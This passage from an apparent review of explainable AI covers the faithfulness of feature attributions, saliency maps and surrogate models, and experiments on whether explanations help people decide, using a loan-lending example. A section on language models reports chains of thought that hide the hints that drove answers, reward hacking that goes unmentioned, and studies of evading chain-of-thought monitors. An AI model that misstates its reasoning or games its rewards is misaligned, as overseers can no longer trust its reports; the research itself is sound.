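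In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach in experiments with people. Participants who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than those who received either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to disregard the system when they should have relied on it. The gain in accuracy suggests that the approach was still worthwhile in these tasks, but it might not be if the model were much more accurate than the people using it. Because Miller is a co-author, a test by researchers with no stake in the proposal would be stronger evidence.

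*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the approach to images with a tool that shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, based on visual concepts that people can recognise. A dermatologist has time to examine this evidence, but a lender that decides thousands of applications automatically has nobody to do so. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at that scale.

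## Whether explanations describe what the model does

A surrogate tree, a list of feature scores or a counterfactual can be wrong about the model it is meant to explain. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output. Fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's, is much easier to measure, but Rudin pointed out that a surrogate can match the outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

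### Same outputs, different reasons

Suppose banks charge one late fee for every missed payment, so the two counts are always equal in a lender's records. Network A refuses anyone with two or more missed payments and ignores fees. Network B refuses anyone with two or more fees and ignores missed payments. The two networks make the same decision on every past applicant. A surrogate tree that checks only for two or more missed payments has 100 per cent fidelity to both networks, but it is faithful only to how A decides.

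The difference between the networks matters once the two numbers no longer match. Suppose an applicant's record shows two missed payments, but she made one of them on time. Her bank corrects that entry but forgets to cancel the fee. Network A would now approve her, but network B would refuse her again. If the lender using B had shown her the tree, she would have worked to correct an entry that B ignores.

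To expose this, the lender has to invent a record with two missed payments and no fees and run it through the network, because checking the tree against more past loans can't do so. Most tests of faithfulness work this way, changing one input and holding the rest fixed. But the network wasn't trained on such records, so its output may not indicate how it treats ordinary applicants.

Rankings of features are also unreliable when the features are correlated. If the lender retrains every month, it may get network A in March and network B in April, with the same accuracy. A ranking that describes both networks correctly has to reverse between the two months, so one that stays the same is wrong about one of the networks unless it leaves the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, all three at once, when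 features are strongly correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that feature attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. A joint score for missed payments and their fees would be true of both networks, but it wouldn't tell the applicant which entry to correct.

### Saliency maps of a network that has learned nothing

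Researchers had often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested them by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers and making the maps again. Randomizing the weights destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned ought to change.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the networks' weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. The networks included Inception, trained on photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards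 negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no training.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several stages of randomisation, and the new maps still correlated with the old ones if the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the label. When they took this into account, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. Someone who only looked at the maps could have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

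In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network's accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence, as if the network had learned to recognise zeros.

A method that fails such a test has a serious defect, but passing is only weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The failures also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. In a photograph of a single bird, a correct map may look like an outline of the bird, so the original test could have failed Guided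 Backpropagation even though its maps were correct. Photographs of single objects are therefore poorly suited to checking whether a map is correct.

### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, which may make it harder for a lender to know whether an explanation is safe to use. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. To judge disagreement, they mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs, and ignored the exact scores, which aren't comparable between methods. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and said they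 could trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

Krishna and colleagues then compared four gradient methods, LIME and a version of SHAP on four data sets. The methods often disagreed, and the disagreement was generally worse with more features, as in a German data set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features compared with the COMPAS data with seven. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had almost no correlation (0.001).

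They also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. The most common reasons for a choice were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33 per cent) and that one explanation fitted the person's intuition (32 per cent). Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose of an explanation, since a developer looking for a fault needs to know if the model relies on features that ought not to matter.

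The paper reports that 86 per cent of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no way to resolve a disagreement. That figure comes from only 14 people, who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer and two proposed measuring fidelity.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares an applicant with a group. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are faithful to the model. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed consistently, but SmoothGrad is itself an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input.

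### What the impossibility theorem proves

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help her. A SHAP score for income does not necessarily show this. Suppose she earns €30,000, and a third of applicants earn €20,000, a third €30,000 and a third €40,000. The table gives the approval scores of three networks that use only income.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
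| Score at €20,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Score at €30,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score at €40,000 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Her SHAP score for income | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Earning more would help her with the first network, harm her with the second and make no difference with the third. Her SHAP score is zero for all three because her own score equals the average.

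*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

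The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether a higher income raises the score or lowers it. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the person uses:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

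A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, reaches this limit. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution score, some model has both, so the score can't rule out either possibility.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the comparison group includes values further away. They also assume that the model could be any of a rich class, including models that behave one way near the applicant and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class.

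The theorem doesn't rule out attributions in every case. If the lender's model is known to be linear, attributions describe its behaviour correctly. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. LIME is outside the theorem because it is not complete. The theorem also covers the worst case over all possible models, and attributions may be more reliable for the networks people actually train.

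Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions can be used to predict if raising a feature increases a model's output. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, one of them about credit approval, and ran each network on slightly changed copies of an example to find the correct answer. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

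These experiments are better evidence that people misuse SHAP than that SHAP is false. A score of zero is correct when the applicant's income puts her neither above nor below the average, but it doesn't show whether a different income would change the result. Someone who wants to know that can change the income and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, provided that its output can't change too abruptly. A lender can easily run its own network that many times, but an applicant can't.

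### Benchmarks since 2025

Researchers can score an attribution method properly if they already know how the model works. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore build small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour that might confuse an attribution method. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, just as a normal temperature should not reassure a doctor if the patient has just taken fever medicine. In another, a value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero does, but some methods multiply by the value and so give it no credit. When they tested common methods on these networks, they also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods.

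*WOMBAT* (2026) applies the same idea to chemistry, with models built to detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule. Gradient methods and a sampling version of SHAP did significantly better than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which were designed for networks that process graphs but did no better than random for most groups of atoms. Even Integrated Gradients made mistakes, in one case giving more credit to an irrelevant carbon atom than to part of the group the model was built to detect. The ranking is useful to chemists, but a method that works on these models may not work on a trained network that computes its answers in a messier way.

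To test an explanation of a trained network, researchers usually remove the features it ranks as important and measure how much the output changes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed features, such as noise or plausible content. Some tests favour certain methods by construction. For example, one test checks whether the importance scores add up to the change in the output, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that "complete" methods pass trivially, because their scores add up this way by definition.

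Two well-known tests can give opposite results for a correct explanation. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the features named in an explanation are removed, and sufficiency measures how well the output holds up when only those features remain. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with two missed payments and anyone with debts over €20,000, and an applicant has both. The explanation "two missed payments" passes the sufficiency test because they are enough for a refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because her debts would still disqualify her if they were removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put eight such tests into one mathematical form and found that they rest on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. Some require it to predict changes in the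 output, some to name what the output depends on, and some to name what is enough to support the output.

All these tests assume an owner who is trying to be accurate, but people can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

### Language models that explain themselves

The reviews of 2018 and 2019 appeared before large language models were widely used. The tests above mostly concern what Gilpin and colleagues called explanations of processing. Language models also fit another of their categories, explanation-producing systems, because they can write out reasons in ordinary sentences. Many write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps read like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether that record is accurate.

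Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased prompts toward particular answers. In one version, the right answer to every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the bias, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. In their chains of thought, the models gave other reasons for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

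Later models are trained to reason and produce much longer chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave two of them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit faults in the scoring of their training tasks. They exploited these faults in over 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so in their chain of thought less than 2 per cent of the time.

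Without such planted hints, the failures look rarer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, is making up at least one argument. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in 13 per cent of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on in 0.04 per cent. The test catches only contradictions, so it would miss a model that misstates its reasons without contradicting itself.

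*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the results vary. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write them, and the text is then part of the computation. In the paper's experiments, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such problems, which supports this explanation.

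A loan application contains a few facts, and a language model could probably decide on it without written steps, so a lender shouldn't assume that the reasons the model writes are the ones that determined its decision. The lender could change only the stated reason and see whether the decision changes, then do the same with something the model didn't mention, such as the applicant's name. The percentages above come from models of 2023 to 2025 and may not hold for newer ones, but this test works on any model.

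### Looking for the computation inside

Mechanistic interpretability extends what Gilpin and colleagues called explanations of representation. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. One pattern might be active whenever the text concerns Texas. Researchers also call these patterns features, but they are internal to the model, unlike input features such as an applicant's income. A circuit is a chain of these internal features that the model uses to carry out a computation.

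To test whether a pattern does what its label suggests, researchers suppress it or replace it with another, then check whether the output changes as they predicted. The method is the same as with the invented loan record, except that the change takes place inside the network.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answers Austin, either because it has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or because it first works out the state. The researchers found patterns for Texas that were active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with patterns for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model works out the state first, because the question still mentioned Dallas.

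They also found that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When they asked how it had done this, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method is correct, and so was the answer of 95, so nothing in the text revealed that the model had used a different one.

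Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They traced the circuits in a surrogate, a replacement network that has more readable parts but leaves some of the original's activity unexplained. The evidence that these circuits describe the original network comes from interventions on that network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that even interventions can fail to rule out rival explanations.

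Even when a model's internal patterns are readable, someone still has to work out which ones mattered. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal patterns with what happened when the researchers strengthened or weakened each pattern. For a linear classifier that read the patterns, the scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26) but hardly at all with its direction (−0.05), so they did not show whether a pattern pushed the output up or down. The classifier's own weights correlated better with direction, at 0.41.

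### Whether an approximate explanation is enough

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) revive Rudin's dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and conclude that every post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Defenders of post-hoc explanations can reply that an explanation only has to be right about what it claims. For example, a counterfactual can correctly identify a change to the input that would change the output, while leaving out nearly everything about the network.

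Shanklin and colleagues develop this reply by arguing that nobody can say whether a list of important features is faithful before settling what the list claims and which comparisons would refute it. Both depend on what the explanation is for. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse. A notice must give the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

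Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a form of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved profile. Shanklin and colleagues show with an example that this can hide the most useful reason. In the example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

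| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the lender had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it, although correcting that entry would help her most. The Shapley shares are a defensible way to divide responsibility but a bad guide to finding errors. Changing one factor at a time isn't always right either. If either of two faults is enough for a penalty and she has both, correcting only one changes nothing, so a notice based on this method would name neither.

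The lender can therefore choose a test only after it has decided what people will do with the explanation.

| Purpose | What the explanation claims | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an error in an application | This entry affected the refusal | Correct the entry, alone and together with others, and rerun the model that made the decision |
| Advising an applicant | This change would lead to approval | Run the changed record, including side effects such as a new job, on the model in use when she reapplies |
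| Showing a regulator how the model treats people | The model follows this general rule | Compare rule and model on real and invented applicants, including some for whom linked features come apart, and report the mismatches for each group |
| Finding a fault in a classifier | It relies on the background | Change only the background and count how many labels change |

An approximate explanation can be good enough for some purposes. If a surrogate tree agrees with the model in 92 per cent of cases and the mismatches are spread evenly, it may be good enough for a regulator who wants to know where to look. It is not good enough for telling one applicant why she was refused.

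Many people who use explanations don't test whether they describe what the model does. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the 617 research papers they analysed claimed to evaluate this property, called faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

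## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can describe the lender's network correctly and still be useless to the person who reads it. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels at which researchers can test explanations, and Gilpin and colleagues repeat them in their review.

In an application-grounded test, real users do their real task. The lender might give explanations to half of its loan officers for a month and count how many mistaken refusals each group catches. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare a system's explanations with ones written by people, since a note from an experienced colleague may help just as much.

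In a human-grounded test, people without special training do a simpler version of the task. Volunteers could read an explanation and an invented application, then predict whether the network would approve it. Or they could see a refusal and say what change to the application would reverse it.

A functionally grounded test involves no people. The lender would use a measurable proxy for clarity, such as the number of questions in a surrogate tree, and look for the method that reaches a given fidelity with the fewest questions. This is the cheapest kind of test, but it relies on earlier experiments showing that people understand smaller trees better.

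### How often researchers test with people

Adadi and Berrada found in 2018 that only about 5 per cent of the papers they reviewed were about evaluation. That figure covers every kind of evaluation, including functionally grounded tests, which don't involve people.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the papers that test explanations with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the database Scopus. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had tested a method with people.

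The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search covered "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". A paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" would therefore count as untested. The search would also have missed both of the large experiments described below, because neither abstract contains any of the search phrases.

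Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included tests with users. That is probably a better estimate for prominent work, but it still means that most methods are not tested with users.

Many of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used college students to judge explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and many measured little more than whether people found the method explainable.

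### What researchers can measure

The simplest measure of whether an explanation helps is satisfaction, or how highly people rate it. Researchers can also test whether people can predict the model's output, called simulation. They can ask people how much they trust the model, or observe reliance, which is how often people follow its recommendations. They can also check whether people's own decisions are correct.

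An explanation can improve some of these but not others. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with the network's help, and the network's recommendation is right for 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| All recommendations followed | 80 | 88 |
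| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

The officer relies on the network more but decides no better, because the explanations are as persuasive when the network is wrong as when it is right. Reliance is appropriate only if people follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, so a single figure for trust or agreement can't measure whether reliance is appropriate.

If the network is right in a share *a* of cases, and the officer follows a share *r* of its right recommendations and *w* of its wrong ones, the officer's accuracy is:

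a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

An officer who always followed the network would get 80 decisions right, four more than in the table. To do better than that, the officer has to correct more of the network's mistakes than they add of their own, so (1 − a)(1 − w) must be larger than a(1 − r). Researchers call it complementary performance when the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

### Clear and opaque models of apartment prices

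*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions from a linear model. For some people the model used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used all eight. In each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw a black box.

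The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people with the opaque eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely.

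People made better estimates for ordinary apartments with a model than without one. They would have done better still by copying the model's estimates, because on average their adjustments made the estimates worse.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see that weight corrected the mistake less than people who were shown the model as a black box.

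A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result, except that the difference in reported confidence disappeared. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ their final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who changes their estimate from $600,000 to $800,000 after the model predicts $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. People gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the opaque eight-feature one, and those who could see the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes.

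Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the clear model again did worse when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown. A lender could copy both remedies by having its officers record their own view first and flagging unusual applications.

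The finding about mistakes rests on a few apartments with too many bathrooms, and the participants were not property experts. The researchers used the readable model's weights to find apartments it would get wrong, which they note would have been harder with a black box. So a readable model can help someone who has time to look for faults, even if it can hinder someone working through cases.

### When people and the AI are equally good

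Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. The AI usually performed far better than the people did, as in these four examples from their list.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
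| Predicting dangerously low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In a task where the AI would do better alone than people do with its help, anything that makes them follow it more often raises their score, even if they understand nothing.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, with help from an AI that was right 65 per cent of the time. Participants who judged reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90 per cent right, so they couldn't expect to earn it by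 following the AI blindly.

One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups saw explanations as well. For the reviews, the explanations were words that LIME had highlighted or phrases that one of the researchers had picked out. For the logic questions, they were short arguments for the answers, written by a researcher.

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations added no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89 per cent. People who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer got 88 per cent. Each group had about 100 people, so by a rough calculation the true effect of the highlights lies between 2.5 points worse and half a point better, which rules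 out a large benefit on this task.

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right showed why. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the loan officer in the table above. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught participants to rely on the AI less.

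The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. When a researcher wrote the explanations, 70 per cent of the beer group found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. Customer ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to whether this version improved people's accuracy.

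The adaptive version resembles Miller's evaluative AI, except that evaluative AI makes no recommendation. Evaluative AI did improve people's decisions in Le and colleagues' experiments, so leaving out the recommendation may matter more than adding the other side of the argument.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA's XAI programme tested explanations on far more people. The agency formulated it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), write that DARPA wanted explanations for people who depend on an AI's output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's alarms to pursue, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. DARPA wanted these users to learn when the system is likely to succeed or fail, and perhaps how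 to correct it.

Eleven teams built systems. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was responsible for the evaluation. The first phase lasted 18 months and the second was to last 30.

DARPA sought and received a range of techniques. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on readable models based on logic and probability. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts inside a trained network and built a causal model of the effects. Oregon State University designed an interface for exploring the decisions of a program that plays a strategy game. A team at Rutgers University picked the training examples that would best teach a user how a classifier decides.

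Gunning and Aha insist that measuring an explanation's effectiveness requires users. Their framework covers users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they know when to trust the system. It also covers the explanation's quality by criteria set in advance. The experiments were to compare four conditions: full explanations, partial explanations, the same system without explanations, and the best available system that could not explain itself. They needed the fourth condition as well as the third because an explainable system might predict less well than an ordinary one, and comparing it with the same system without explanations would not reveal that loss.

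Matt Turek of DARPA summed up the results in 2021, in slides titled *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance as crowd workers. Turek's main conclusions were:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only decide.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is difficult enough for them to help.
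- They help more when the AI is wrong, and especially in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Measurements can change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice increases their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The first and last of these conclusions are about preference and trust, and the experiment with beer reviews shows that these can rise without any gain in accuracy. The fourth agrees with the apartment experiments. The third conflicts with what Bansal and colleagues found on two of their three tasks. Turek's slides can't settle the disagreement because they give no effect sizes for these conclusions, and the report they cite dates from May 2019, halfway through the programme.

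In one project the slides also describe, radiologists looked at chest scans with the Rutgers team's examples beside them. They learned something about the algorithm, but they could predict its answer better than they could tell whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the diagnosis is what matters to the patient. In another project, people used a tool from Carnegie Mellon University to look for classifiers that an attacker had altered to mislabel images containing a hidden trigger. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better at this than automated systems.

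One of the programme's teams, at Charles River Analytics, concluded that explanations "need to be highly tailored to their scenario" (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). If so, the portfolio of techniques that the programme hoped to give developers is only part of what they need, since each new use would require its own tests.

Afroogh and colleagues judge the programme more harshly, blaming it for making post-hoc explanation the mainstream approach and readable models an afterthought. The programme's plan listed readable models as one of three strategies, so the criticism is unfair to the plan, though it may be fair about the programme's influence. Afroogh and colleagues also report a study by Hoffman of 34 XAI systems published from 2019 to 2021. Most of the systems offered shallow explanations, such as highlighted features. Explanations in which the user and the system adapt to each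 other contributed most to understanding but were used least.

### What the experiments show together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), measured in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between averages by the spread of individual results. If that spread were 10 percentage points, the combination would score 2.3 points lower.

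The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved their performance, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work with a pipeline of AI agents that search for new experiments and extract the results with little human involvement. Its estimate is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The two intervals overlap, so the situation may not have changed. If it has become worse, the likely reason is that newer AIs more often outperform the people they work with. The agents may also have made mistakes in their review.

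Both averages compare human-AI combinations with people or AI alone, so they don't measure the effect of adding explanations to recommendations. They do show how hard it is for a person to improve on a good model. A loan officer who checks an accurate network's recommendations will probably introduce more mistakes than they correct unless something helps them tell the good recommendations from the bad ones. Explanations were supposed to do that, but in the best controlled experiment they mostly didn't.

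### Whether these were fair tests

Defenders of explanations can object that in many experiments explanations had no chance to help. A person can tell whether a beer review is positive by reading it. Highlighting a few words adds no information, so it can only draw attention to part of the review or persuade. By contrast, when an explanation attributes a decision to low income, an officer with a payslip in the file can check the income.

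This objection is sound for the reviews but weaker for the logic questions, which were hard for people and came with arguments that did contain something new. However, a researcher wrote those arguments to support each answer. They may have been good reasons, but they were not faithful explanations, because they did not describe how the AI had chosen its answer. That part of the experiment therefore tested whether people can resist a plausible argument. The highlighted words came from LIME, and they may not have been faithful either.

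The choice of participants is also open to question. Crowd workers have no experience with the model and little reason to learn its weaknesses, whereas an officer who uses the same network for a year might learn to recognise the explanations that come with its mistakes. Turek's remark that measurements change over time suggests that a single session can mislead, but not whether it overstates or understates the benefit of explanations.

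The experiments mostly measured whether explanations made people's predictions more accurate, which is not what a refused loan applicant needs. She wants to find an error, contest the decision or get a loan next time, and an explanation could help her with all of these without making any loan officer more accurate. The evidence is more favourable for developers looking for faults. The tool for finding tampered classifiers helped, as did LIME's pictures of the snow behind the wolves, although the LIME experiment had no comparison group.

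These replies limit what anyone can conclude from the failures, but they are not evidence that explanations work. Someone who sells explanations to lenders as a way to improve loan officers' decisions still has to show that the decisions improve.

### A design that would answer the objection

The lender could run one experiment with its officers and another with applicants.

For the first, it would use old loans whose outcomes it knows, and test officers and the network separately to find loans on which they are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Officers would also receive documents that the network never saw, such as payslips. The lender would then assign them at random to four groups:

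- The first decides without the network.
- The second sees its recommendation and confidence.
- The third also sees an explanation that the lender has already tested for faithfulness.
- The fourth sees an equally long explanation that belongs to a different application.

If the third group did no better than the second, the explanations would be useless for this purpose. If the fourth group followed the network as often as the third, officers would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The lender should record accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, and repeat the measurement after some months of use. It should also publish its hypotheses in advance, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did.

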